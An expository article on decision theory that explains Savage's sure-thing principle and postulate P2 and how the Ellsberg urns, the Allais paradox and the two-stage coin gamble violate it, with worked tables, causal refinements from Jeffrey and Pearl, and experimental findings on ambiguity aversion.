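# Violations of the sure-thing principle: the Ellsberg paradox, the two-stage gamble and expected-utility reasoning

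## Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, under uncertainty. In its standard model, subjective expected utility, a person assigns a probability to each way things could turn out and a number, called a utility, to each result, then takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The model is closely tied to the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer one option to another on learning that some event happened, and also on learning that it did not, you should prefer it without knowing. People seem to violate this principle in a couple of simple choice problems, even though it sounds hard to deny.

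In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to picture two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. You know that one urn has 50 of each, but you know nothing about the mix in the other. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Ellsberg asked people informally, and most would rather bet on red from the 50–50 urn than on red from the other, and the same was true for black. No single chance of drawing red from the unknown urn seems to explain both choices, since the red choice makes sense if that chance is below one half and the black choice if it is above.

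The other problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, is a repeated coin bet. You have played once, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and must decide whether to take the same bet again. Most people said yes when they knew they had won the first time, and so did most who knew they had lost. When they had to decide before hearing the first result, most said no, although they could only have won or lost.

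The sure-thing principle matters mainly because the statistician Leonard J. Savage built a theory of choice around it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954). He derived the whole expected-utility model, including the probabilities, from a handful of conditions on a person's preferences. One of those conditions, the postulate P2, is related to the principle but stricter and more formal.

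### States, events, acts and consequences

Savage uses the example of making an omelet. You have broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, is still unbroken. You must use it now or waste it. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away.

A *state* is one way things could turn out, described in every detail that bears on the decision. Here there are two states, since the egg is either good or rotten. An *event* is a set of states. If you were unsure about each egg in a dozen, there would be 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" would contain twelve of them. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person, and an *act* assigns a consequence to every state. The table shows the omelet problem. The utilities in brackets are invented for illustration; Savage gives only the consequences.

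| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, a good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that decision theorists have laid problems out in tables of this kind ever since. The tables can be extended to cover more uncertainty. If you also don't know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelet, you split each state in two and get four columns.

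Savage's acts have no time structure, so a whole plan counts as one act. In the coin problem, "play again if I won, stop if I lost" is a single act, which you can compare with "play again whatever happened". Taken to its limit, this approach would require you to choose one policy for the rest of your life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". People cannot plan even a picnic that thoroughly, so in practice one isolates a small, manageable problem and applies the theory there. Savage admitted that he had no general rule for choosing that problem. An experimenter who writes "win $200, lose $100" on a questionnaire has isolated such a problem and has to hope that the subject sees the same one.

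The choice of consequences needs the same care. Suppose you would rather buy a swimsuit than a tennis racket before a picnic, but reverse this preference on hearing that the picnic will be nowhere near water. If owning a swimsuit were a consequence, you would have violated one of Savage's postulates, because learning an event would have changed your ranking of consequences. Savage's answer is that the consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach holding a racket while they swim, rather than owning either item. That seems right, but anyone defending an odd-looking pattern of choices can try to redescribe the consequences in the same way, so violations are harder to establish than they first appear.

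### The expected-utility rule

Write *f* for an act, *f(s)* for its consequence in state *s*, *P(s)* for the probability that the person gives to *s*, and *u* for utility. With states *s₁* to *sₙ*, the expected utility of *f* is:

EU(*f*) = *P(s₁)·u(f(s₁))* + *P(s₂)·u(f(s₂))* + … + *P(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ))*

The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. (When there are infinitely many states an integral takes the place of the sum.)

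If you think the egg is 90% likely to be good, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. Breaking it into the saucer gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, and throwing it away gives 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1, so you use the bowl. At 80% the expected utilities are 8.0, 8.6 and 7.2, so you use the saucer. With these utilities, the bowl is best when the chance that the egg is good is above 87.5%, and throwing the egg away is best when that chance is below one in three.

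Savage derives utilities from preferences among gambles, not from measurements of pleasure. Suppose the clean six-egg omelet has a utility of 10 and the ruined omelet a utility of 0. If you are indifferent between a certain five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash and a gamble with a 70% chance of the six-egg omelet and a 30% chance of the ruined one, the certain option has a utility of 7. The values 10 and 0 are arbitrary. Savage proves that multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choices.

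### Reading probabilities off bets

For Savage, a probability such as this 90% measures how confident a particular person is in a particular proposition, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. Many statisticians of his day thought instead that probability applied only to repeatable processes such as coin tosses, and that the evidence for it could come only from repetitions. Savage did not want to find out someone's probabilities simply by asking, because an answer about one's feelings may have nothing to do with how one acts.

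Savage's alternative was to offer a prize. A person has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. You offer the person a dollar for picking one that turns out to be good. Either way, you will exchange both eggs for two that are guaranteed good, so the dollar is the only thing at stake. If the person picks the brown egg, then for that person the brown egg is more likely to be good.

Let *a* be the prize and *b* the result of not winning it. The expected utility of betting on an event *A* is *u(b)* + *P(A)* × [*u(a)* − *u(b)*]. The term in brackets is the same for every event, so the better bet is always the one on the more probable event, whatever the size of the prize.

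Ellsberg illustrates the test with a cricket example from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. The captains roll a die, and Australia bats first if it lands on one, England if it lands on anything else. Shackle thought that, for a single throw, the only meaningful answer to "who will bat first?" was that we do not know. Ellsberg replied that most of us would happily bet on England and give good odds, and that the bet gives "England is more likely" its meaning.

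He cautions that if the captains toss a coin instead, and you don't care which side you back, it does not follow that you give each side a probability of one half. You might judge each bet only by its worst outcome. Since either bet can leave you with nothing, you would then be indifferent without using probabilities at all. To tell the difference, an observer has to see several of your choices and check that they are consistent. For instance, if you would rather stake a prize on *A* than on *B*, you should also rather stake it on "not *B*" than on "not *A*". Ellsberg's urn bettors fail this check.

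Comparisons like these only rank events by how likely you think they are. To get a numerical probability, you can compare an event with sets of equally likely outcomes, such as the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses of a coin you believe is fair. If you would swap a bet on rain tomorrow for a bet on 308 of those sequences, but not for a bet on 307, your probability of rain is about 0.30. More tosses would give a more precise figure. Savage's proof uses essentially this procedure.

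### What the theorem proves

Unlike the egg bet, Savage's theorem starts from preferences between acts and assumes no probabilities. The person must be able to rank any two acts, and the rankings must not form a cycle (P1). A preference between two acts must not depend on what they pay in states where both pay the same (P2). Learning that an event happened must not change how the person ranks consequences (P3), and which of two events the person would rather bet on must not depend on the prize (P4). The person must prefer some consequence to some other (P5), and must be able to divide the states so finely that changing an act on any one piece would not overturn a definite preference (P6). The last postulate, P7, covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

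If someone's preferences satisfy all these postulates, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and a utility scale that is unique apart from its zero and unit, for which the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. In the proof, P1 to P5 ensure that the ordering of events by bets behaves as an ordering by probability should, and P6 lets Savage assign numerical probabilities to events. He then shows that two acts offering the same chances of the same consequences must be equally good, so acts can be treated as lotteries. Finally, he obtains the utilities by following an existing proof by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

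Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility must satisfy P1, P2 and P3 (Baccelli and Hartmann 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*). P2 must hold because states in which two acts have the same consequence add the same amount to both acts' expected utilities, so they cannot affect which is larger. An experimenter can therefore test the model without measuring anyone's probabilities or utilities. One set of choices that violates P2 is enough to refute it, because no probabilities and utilities could reproduce those choices, provided the states and consequences are described correctly.

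Savage distinguished two ways to read his postulates. As predictions about behaviour, he thought they were crude and had flagrant exceptions. He cared about the second reading, which treats them as something like logic, a standard for finding inconsistencies in your own choices. He said that his main use for them was "to police my own decisions for consistency". On this reading, people's violations of the postulates don't show that the postulates are wrong, just as their mistakes in logic don't show that logic is wrong.

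Savage saw no way to refute someone who knowingly violates his postulates and prefers their own taste. He could offer only his own experience. When he caught himself preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt much as he did when he found that his beliefs contradicted each other, and on inspection he no longer held at least one of the three preferences. So the evidence for or against the norm is what people do after they notice the conflict.

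The theory also does not determine which preference to give up when preferences are inconsistent. Savage's example is someone who thinks all 32 results of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also thinks four or five heads more likely than heads on the first two tosses. If the results are equally likely, the probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32, so one of the two judgments must be given up. Most of us would keep the equal chances, but nothing in the postulates requires this.

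According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, rational choosers need not calculate expected utility, but only act *as if* they maximised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report several philosophers' worry that the probabilities and utilities derived from a person's preferences need not match what that person actually believes and wants. The encyclopedia's own view is that the match is still the best explanation of why the representation fits.

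### Learning from evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* once you have evidence *E*: *P(H|E)* = *P(E|H)* × *P(H)* / *P(E)*. Suppose an urn has either 75 red balls and 25 black ones or the reverse, and you think the two are equally likely. If you draw a red ball, the probability that the urn is mostly red rises from 0.5 to (0.75 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.75. If you put the ball back and draw red again, it rises to 0.9.

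Savage derives conditional probability from preferences too. The probability of *H* given *E* is the one you use when betting on *H* if only the states in *E* count. He also interprets it as the probability you would assign to *H* after observing *E*, which makes it his account of learning from experience.

### Risk and uncertainty

Long before Savage, the economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that some uncertainty cannot be measured. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, from calculation or past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others. He needed the distinction to explain profit, which he thought depends on uncertainty. A business that knows the odds can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, so known risks bring no profit under perfect competition. Less famously,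 he also held that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single decision, because people express their hunches as probabilities anyway.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure such hunches. He defined a degree of belief as the extent to which you are prepared to act on it, so if you believe something to degree one third, you will accept a bet on it at two to one. If your bets are consistent with one another, you can treat every uncertainty as a risk, using probabilities that come from your own beliefs. This includes the unknown urn. If you think all 101 possible mixes are equally likely, your probability of drawing red is their average, one half, the same as for the 50–50 urn.

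Savage conceded that we are "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that his theory could not express the difference. He considered assigning probabilities to probabilities, but objected that they average out to a single number. In the 1972 edition he added a footnote on the tempting alternative of giving a person a set of probability measures instead of one.

Ellsberg thought Savage's postulates incidentally provided the test that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty had lacked. By this test, an uncertainty is not a risk if people who bet on it violate the postulates and, after thinking it over, still do not want to obey them.

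## What the sure-thing principle says, and how P2 goes further

Savage introduces the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property. How good the purchase looks depends partly on the next presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. So he decides to buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage concedes that few decisions are this easy, but apart perhaps from the requirement that people can rank their options, he knows of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

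His more careful statement also covers indifference. Suppose you would definitely prefer *f* to *g* if you learned that an event had happened, and would be indifferent if you learned that it hadn't. Then you should definitely prefer *f* now, unless you think the event is practically impossible. A businessman who would want the property if a Republican won, and wouldn't care if a Democrat won, should buy it.

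Savage didn't make the principle an axiom because it is about what people would prefer if they *knew* something, and his theory has no term for knowledge. To make it one, he would have had to add terms for knowledge and possibility, and more postulates about how they behave. Instead, he treated it as a "loose" principle and looked for a postulate that expresses the same idea using only preferences between acts.

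### From the principle to P2

Savage defines "he would prefer *f* to *g* if he knew that *E* happened" using only the preferences of someone who doesn't know whether *E* happened. If *E* happened, the outcomes of *f* and *g* outside *E* shouldn't matter. Savage therefore changes the two acts so that they have the same outcomes as each other outside *E*, and looks at which one the person prefers. Any remaining preference must come from the acts' outcomes inside *E*.

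There are many ways to make the two acts agree outside *E*, however, and this method only works if they all give the same answer. P2 is the assumption that they do. Write *fEh* for the act that pays what *f* pays if *E* happens and what *h* pays if it doesn't, and write ≽ for "is at least as good as". P2 is then the condition that, for all acts *f*, *g*, *h* and *h′* and every event *E*:

*fEh* ≽ *gEh* if and only if *fEh′* ≽ *gEh′*

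In an example with invented figures, the businessman can buy the property or lease it. If the Republican wins, the city may build a railway station nearby. Buying then pays $100,000 with a station and nothing without one, while leasing pays $40,000 either way. If the Democrat wins, buying and leasing pay the same amount, which is zero for *f* and *g* and $40,000 for *f′* and *g′*.

| Act | Republican wins, station | Republican wins, no station | Democrat wins |
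|---|---|---|---|
| *f* (buy) | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| *g* (lease) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| *f′* (buy) | $100,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| *g′* (lease) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The top pair and the bottom pair differ only in the last column, where the two acts in each pair have the same payoff. Under P2, a businessman who prefers *f* to *g* must therefore prefer *f′* to *g′*. He could plausibly violate P2 by buying in the top pair, because he could easily end up with nothing anyway, and leasing in the bottom pair, because leasing guarantees him $40,000.

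### How much P2 adds

This businessman may also violate the informal principle. Suppose he learns that the Republican has won. In both pairs he now has the same choice, between a gamble on the station and a certain $40,000. A Democratic win would leave him indifferent, so if he would buy in both cases, the informal principle implies that he should prefer *f* to *g* and *f′* to *g′*, just as P2 requires.

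To violate P2 while following the informal principle, the businessman would have to choose differently after hearing the same news, depending on what a Democratic win would have paid him. For instance, he might buy in the top pair but lease in the bottom one, because there he would hate to lose money he could have had for certain. P2 rules this out, but the informal principle allows it. Decision theorists call the missing assumption consequentialism, the assumption that your preferences after an event depend only on what can still happen. Combined with a willingness to carry out your earlier plans, it implies P2. Savage thought it would hold under any reasonable interpretation of his question, so he built it into his postulate without a separate argument.

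Yang Liu argues in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (2017) that P2 is strictly stronger than the idea Savage started from. Liu counts *f* as preferred to *g* given *E* only if *fEh* ≽ *gEh* for every possible *h*. With this definition, P2 implies the sure-thing principle but not vice versa. Liu's counterexample has two consequences, *a* and *b*, and four acts. As an illustration, let *a* be a week at the beach, *b* a week in the mountains, and *E* the event that a coin lands heads.

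| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| *f₁* | beach | beach |
| *f₂* | mountains | beach |
| *f₃* | beach | mountains |
| *f₄* | mountains | mountains |

The person prefers *f₁* to *f₂*, is indifferent between *f₂* and *f₃*, and prefers *f₄* to *f₃*, perhaps because they want to know what to pack. These preferences violate P2, because the person wants the beach on heads if tails means the beach, but the mountains on heads if tails means the mountains. They don't violate the sure-thing principle, which doesn't apply because neither destination is better given heads for every possible *h*.

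On Liu's definition, nobody whose preferences are transitive can violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose *f* is at least as good as *g* given *E*, and also given that *E* fails. Replacing *f*'s payoffs on *E* with *g*'s can't be an improvement, and neither can then replacing the remaining payoffs with *g*'s. The result is *g*, so by transitivity *f* is at least as good as *g*. This argument doesn't use P2. Liu is right that P2 is stronger, but mainly because this version of the principle is so weak.

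Baccelli and Hartmann seem to find the opposite. They prove that, for anyone who can rank all acts without cycles, P2 is equivalent to a dominance condition, a rule that an act at least as good in every case is at least as good overall. In their version, you divide the states into events and pick any single act *h*. For each event, you compare *f* and *g* after replacing their outcomes outside that event with those of *h*. If *f* is at least as good in every comparison, it must be at least as good as *g* overall.

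P2 follows from this condition in a few lines. Suppose *fEh* ≽ *gEh*. On *E*, *fEh′* and *gEh′* give the same outcomes as *f* and *g*, and you already know that *f* does at least as well as *g* there when *h* gives the outcomes outside *E*. Outside *E*, *fEh′* and *gEh′* are identical. So the dominance condition makes *fEh′* at least as good as *gEh′*, as P2 requires.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of "better if *E* happens". For Baccelli and Hartmann, a comparison with one *h* is enough, which assumes that the choice of *h* makes no difference. That assumption is most of what P2 adds. The traveller above violates their condition. When tails means the beach, the traveller prefers the beach on heads. Since *f₃* and *f₄* are the same on tails, *f₃* should be at least as good as *f₄*, but for the traveller it isn't.

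Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000), in *Decomposable Choice under Uncertainty*, argue that splitting a decision into cases and putting it back together is appealing but doesn't require all of P2. Their weaker condition is called decomposability. Suppose you have act *f*, and you wouldn't want to switch to *g* on *E* alone or outside *E* alone. Then you shouldn't want to switch to *g* altogether. You judge each partial switch with *f*'s payoffs held fixed elsewhere, rather than those of an arbitrary act *h*.

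Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, illustrate the difference with an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after an election. She ranks her four possible plans as follows, from best to worst:

1. the wind farm whoever wins
2. the reactor if the Republican wins, and the wind farm if the Democrat does
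3. the reactor whoever wins
4. the wind farm if the Republican wins, and the reactor if the Democrat does

She wants the same project under the Republican as under the Democrat, whether that is the wind farm or the reactor. That violates P2 but not decomposability. If she plans on the wind farm whoever wins, she doesn't want to switch in either case alone or in both. If she plans on the reactor whoever wins, she would like to switch in the Democratic case, so the condition doesn't apply. Unlike Liu's version, this condition could fail, because she could have liked each single switch less than her current plan but both together more.

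According to Baccelli and Hartmann, most decision theorists now use "sure-thing principle" as another name for P2. Savage also used the principle to motivate P3, the postulate that learning an event doesn't change how you rank consequences. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that P3, like P2, is equivalent to a dominance condition. The condition for P3 applies when each event determines the consequence of each act, so you only need to compare two consequences. P2's condition also allows events that leave the consequences uncertain.

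They then combine the two conditions into one, equivalent to P2 and P3 together, and propose it as a formal version of Savage's whole principle. In their example, an Independent is also running, and the winner would determine the outcomes of buying and not buying. The businessman would rather buy if the Republican or the Independent wins, and not buy if the Democrat wins. He finds buying better on balance when he treats a win by either the Democrat or the Independent as one event. The combined condition lets him conclude that he should buy, which neither P2 nor P3 would do alone.

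P2 and P3 are independent, so a person can violate P2 and still obey P3. Such a person need never choose an act that is worse than another in every state, a choice that would be much harder to defend than violating P2.

### When the choice affects the event

Reasoning by cases can also go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So he concludes that he shouldn't study. Let passing be worth 10, and an evening off worth 1:

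| Act | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 0 |
| Don't study | 11 | 1 |

Not studying is better by 1 in both columns. But if studying raises the student's chance of passing from 40% to 90%, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5. His reasoning fails because his choice affects how likely each column is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same example to illustrate the rule that states must be independent of acts. One can also redraw the table so that the states describe how the result depends on the choice, following an idea that the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher David Lewis. One state is then "I pass only if I study", and in that state studying is clearly better.

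The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1982), in *The Sure Thing Principle*, argued that the principle is acceptable only with a qualification. He changed Savage's example so that the election is for mayor and the businessman believes that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, added the assumption that the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. The property is then a good deal once either candidate has won, but a terrible one before the election, because buying it makes the disaster more likely.

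Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where states are independent of acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too much. Suppose men are more likely than women to take a certain drug. Then learning that someone takes it is evidence that this person is a man, so sex and treatment aren't statistically independent. But taking the drug doesn't change anyone's sex. If it is better for men and better for women, it is better for a patient whose sex you don't know. For Pearl, only a causal influence of the act on the event matters. He writes the condition as:

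*P*(*B* | do(*f*)) = *P*(*B* | do(*g*))

"do(*f*)" means choosing *f*, rather than learning that someone chose it. When the condition holds, the expected utilities of *f* and *g* are averages over the same cases with the same weights, so if *f* has the higher utility in each case, it must have the higher average. If the weights differ, *f* can have the higher utility in each case without having the higher average.

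The mathematician Colin Blyth turned this into a game, which Pearl also discusses. In this version, which uses invented numbers, you have the files of 200 patients in two piles, one for the 100 who took a drug and one for the 100 who didn't. You choose a pile, draw a file from it at random, and win a dollar if that patient recovered.

| Pile | Mild cases recovered | Severe cases recovered | All |
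|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 |
| Didn't take it | 9 of 10 (90%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 36 of 100 |

If you knew that your file was a mild case, or knew that it was severe, you would want it to come from the no-drug pile. If you didn't know, you should choose the drug pile. Your choice changes the chance of drawing a mild case from 10% to 90%, so Pearl's condition fails. Blyth told Pearl in 2015 that Savage was concerned about the game at first, but later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl thinks the game is a counterexample to Savage's original wording, but not to the causal version. Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, likewise say that the principle isn't a truth of logic, and derive it in causal settings from coherent preferences and a causal independence condition.

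None of this justifies the choices in either experiment. Bettors have no reason to think that betting on red changes how many red balls are in Ellsberg's urn or which ball is drawn, unless they suspect that someone fills the urn after hearing the bet. In the coin problem, accepting a second bet can't change the first toss, which is already over. When you don't know the result, your choice isn't evidence about it either, so the principle applies under Jeffrey's stricter rule as well as Pearl's.

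### The Allais paradox

People also violate P2 when they know all the probabilities. Savage discusses an example from the economist Maurice Allais, which he represents as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Many people would choose Gamble 1, a certain $500,000, over Gamble 2, which gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would choose Gamble 4, a 10% chance of $2,500,000, over Gamble 3, an 11% chance of $500,000. But on tickets 12 to 100, the two gambles in each pair pay the same, and on tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. Under P2, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage himself first chose 1 and 4. After drawing up the table, he decided that both choices depended on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances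 in eleven of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched to Gamble 3, and he felt that he had corrected an error.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

### Which case violates what

The choices people make in Ellsberg's problem contradict P2, as those in Allais's do. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, people choose between bets before a ball is drawn. Most reverse their preference when both bets also pay on yellow. Nobody asks them what they would prefer after learning whether the ball is yellow. So their choices don't contradict the informal principle unless you assume that, on hearing "not yellow", they would stop caring what yellow would have paid.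 Experimenters can test that assumption separately by asking people to choose again after telling them whether the ball is yellow.

The two-stage gamble appears to contradict the informal principle directly. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the principle as a link between three preferences: one when you know that an event happened, one when you know that it didn't, and one when you don't know. They use a coin problem to test all three, and the majority answers don't fit the principle. This argument requires the same person to give all three answers and to see the same second bet each time, but it doesn't require any assumption about money that the person could have won but didn't.

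## Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg described the two-colour urns first, but the three-colour urn is the simpler test of P2.

### The three-colour urn

Thirty of this urn's 90 balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random. Ellsberg asks you to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Winning balls out of 90 |
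|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 30 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 60 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 30 to 90 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 60 |

People often prefer I to II and IV to III. All four bets offer the same two payoffs, so expected utility favours whichever is more likely to win. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be your probabilities for the three colours. Then:

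- Preferring I to II means that *r* > *b*.
- Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*.

No probabilities can satisfy both. Choosing II and III leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed, and Ellsberg met that pattern less often. Choosing I and III is consistent, because you may think there are few black balls, and choosing II and IV is consistent too.

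Under P2, the yellow column should not affect either choice, because bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Without that column, I is identical to III and II is identical to IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

The last column of the table suggests that people prefer bets whose number of winning balls they know. Adding a prize on yellow gives the bet on black known chances and the bet on red unknown chances. Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for uncertainty in which your information doesn't settle the probabilities. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known chances that no single set of probabilities could explain. Both choices are needed to show it, since you might choose I over II just because you think black is rare.

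### The two-colour urns

Most people would rather bet on an urn known to be half red and half black than on one with an unknown mix of the two, whether they bet on red or on black. Under expected utility, these preferences imply that the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is both below and above one half, which is impossible.

The conflict with Savage's postulates is harder to see, because the bets are on different urns and there is no shared column to cover up. In a footnote, Ellsberg gets around this by marking each ball with the urn it came from and pouring all 200 into one big urn. You then draw a single ball. Suppose you still prefer the known urn for both colours. The argument goes like this:

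1. You would rather win on a known-urn red ball than on an unknown-urn red ball.
2. Neither bet pays on a known-urn black ball. By P2, your preference should survive if both bets now pay on it. So you would rather win on any known-urn ball than on "unknown-urn red or known-urn black".
3. There are 100 balls from each urn, so you should be indifferent between winning on any known-urn ball and winning on any unknown-urn ball. By P1, which requires a consistent ranking, you can swap one for the other. So you would rather win on any unknown-urn ball than on "unknown-urn red or known-urn black".
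4. Both of these bets pay on an unknown-urn red ball. By P2, you can remove that prize from both. So you would rather win on an unknown-urn black ball than on a known-urn black ball.

But you also preferred the known urn for black, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, you have to give up P1 or P2. Ellsberg adds that if you are indifferent between the colours in each urn, as most people say they are, a single preference between the urns is enough for a contradiction.

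P2 alone is enough if you imagine drawing one ball from each urn, so that a state is a pair of colours.

| Bet | Both red | Unknown red, known black | Unknown black, known red | Both black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red, unknown urn | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black, unknown urn | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Black, known urn | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

In the outer columns, the two red bets pay the same as each other, and so do the two black bets. In the middle columns, red from the known urn pays the same as black from the unknown urn, and red from the unknown urn pays the same as black from the known urn. So under P2, if you prefer the known urn for red, you must prefer the unknown urn for black.

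### What Ellsberg's evidence was

Ellsberg put the bets, with imaginary money, to audiences at the faculty seminars he gave in the late 1950s and to people in private, as Zappia (2016) recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions*. He wrote that he was judging from many responses obtained "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he gave no counts. For the two-colour urns, he reported that a majority preferred the known urn, a small minority preferred the unknown one, and some people were indifferent.

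Ellsberg joked that it was an advantage for his experiment to be hypothetical, because in real life you would probably have a strong preference for one of the colours, which would spoil the first set of questions. He also noted that the economist John Chipman had found much the same results in an almost identical experiment that used boxes of broken matches instead of urns.

Ellsberg gave people a little information about the unknown urn, such as a sample of one red and one black ball, or two of each color. They were then willing to pay somewhat more to draw from it, but still much less than for the known urn.

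The evidence was striking because of who the people were. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson and the statistician Robert Schlaifer obeyed the postulates, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Savage was among those who wanted to keep their violations, at least when Ellsberg last asked him ("I have been reluctant to try him again").

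This is decent evidence that the choices don't come from carelessness or from failing to understand the theory, but weak evidence of how common the choices are. The respondents were not a representative sample, they had nothing at stake, and many of them already had opinions about Savage's postulates.

### How common and how strong the pattern is

Many laboratory experiments have since confirmed the pattern, though with a smaller majority than textbook accounts might suggest. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed 40 urn experiments in 2015. According to the summary of their review in *What I Disbelieve* (2026), slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity averse.

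Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, ran a version of the two-colour problem as part of an experiment with 501 people in Germany. Each participant picked a colour before knowing what it was for. They then chose between two opaque bags of 100 chips, one with a known 50–50 mix and one with an unknown mix, and won €20 if they drew a chip of their colour. Of the 72 people who faced this choice, 61% took the known bag. With a sample that small, the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.076).

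A choice like this doesn't show whether someone strongly prefers one bag or is indifferent and picked at random, so the experimenters also measured how much people disliked the unknown bag. They offered it against a series of known bags, whose chances of winning rose from 25% to 65% in five-point steps, and noted where each person switched. The median switching point was 0.48, the midpoint between the 45% and 50% bags. The typical participant therefore preferred the unknown bag to the 45% bag but preferred the 50% bag to the unknown one. Someone who was indifferent between the unknown bag and the 50% bag might choose the same way.

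By this measure, 63% of the participants were close to neutral. The remaining 26 had a median of 0.43, meaning they would give up about seven percentage points of winning chance to avoid the unknown bag. In the simple choice, 22 of these 26 took the known bag, while the other 46 participants split almost evenly, 22 to 24. The overall majority for the known bag therefore comes almost entirely from a minority with a real aversion to the unknown one.

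People were also somewhat inconsistent. They chose between the unknown bag and the 50% bag once by itself and once in the series, and 73% gave the same answer both times. Some of those who switched were presumably indifferent. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) provides 4,486 urn decisions from 246 adult participant records, which researchers can use to study how stable such choices are when people take part again.

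Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, studied the three-colour problem, with cards in place of balls and white in place of yellow. Their method tests P2 quite directly. They varied the share of red cards in the deck and looked for two switching points for each person:

- *r₁* is the share of red at which the person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.
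- *r₂* is the share of red at which the person is indifferent between "black or white" and "red or white".

The white cards pay the same on both sides of each comparison, so P2 implies that *r₁* = *r₂*. Someone who thinks that black and white are equally likely will have both at one third, and someone who thinks that black is rarer than white will have both below one third. Both patterns are consistent with P2. An ambiguity-averse person will bet on red with fewer red cards and needs more red cards to give up "black or white", so *r₁* falls below one third and *r₂* rises above it.

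The experimenters ran three versions, one at Harvard and two in London. The second version, in London, had 76 participants in the laboratory. Each person made 24 choices, and a computer picked two of those choices to play for real money. The average payout was $22 at Harvard and around £13 in the second version.

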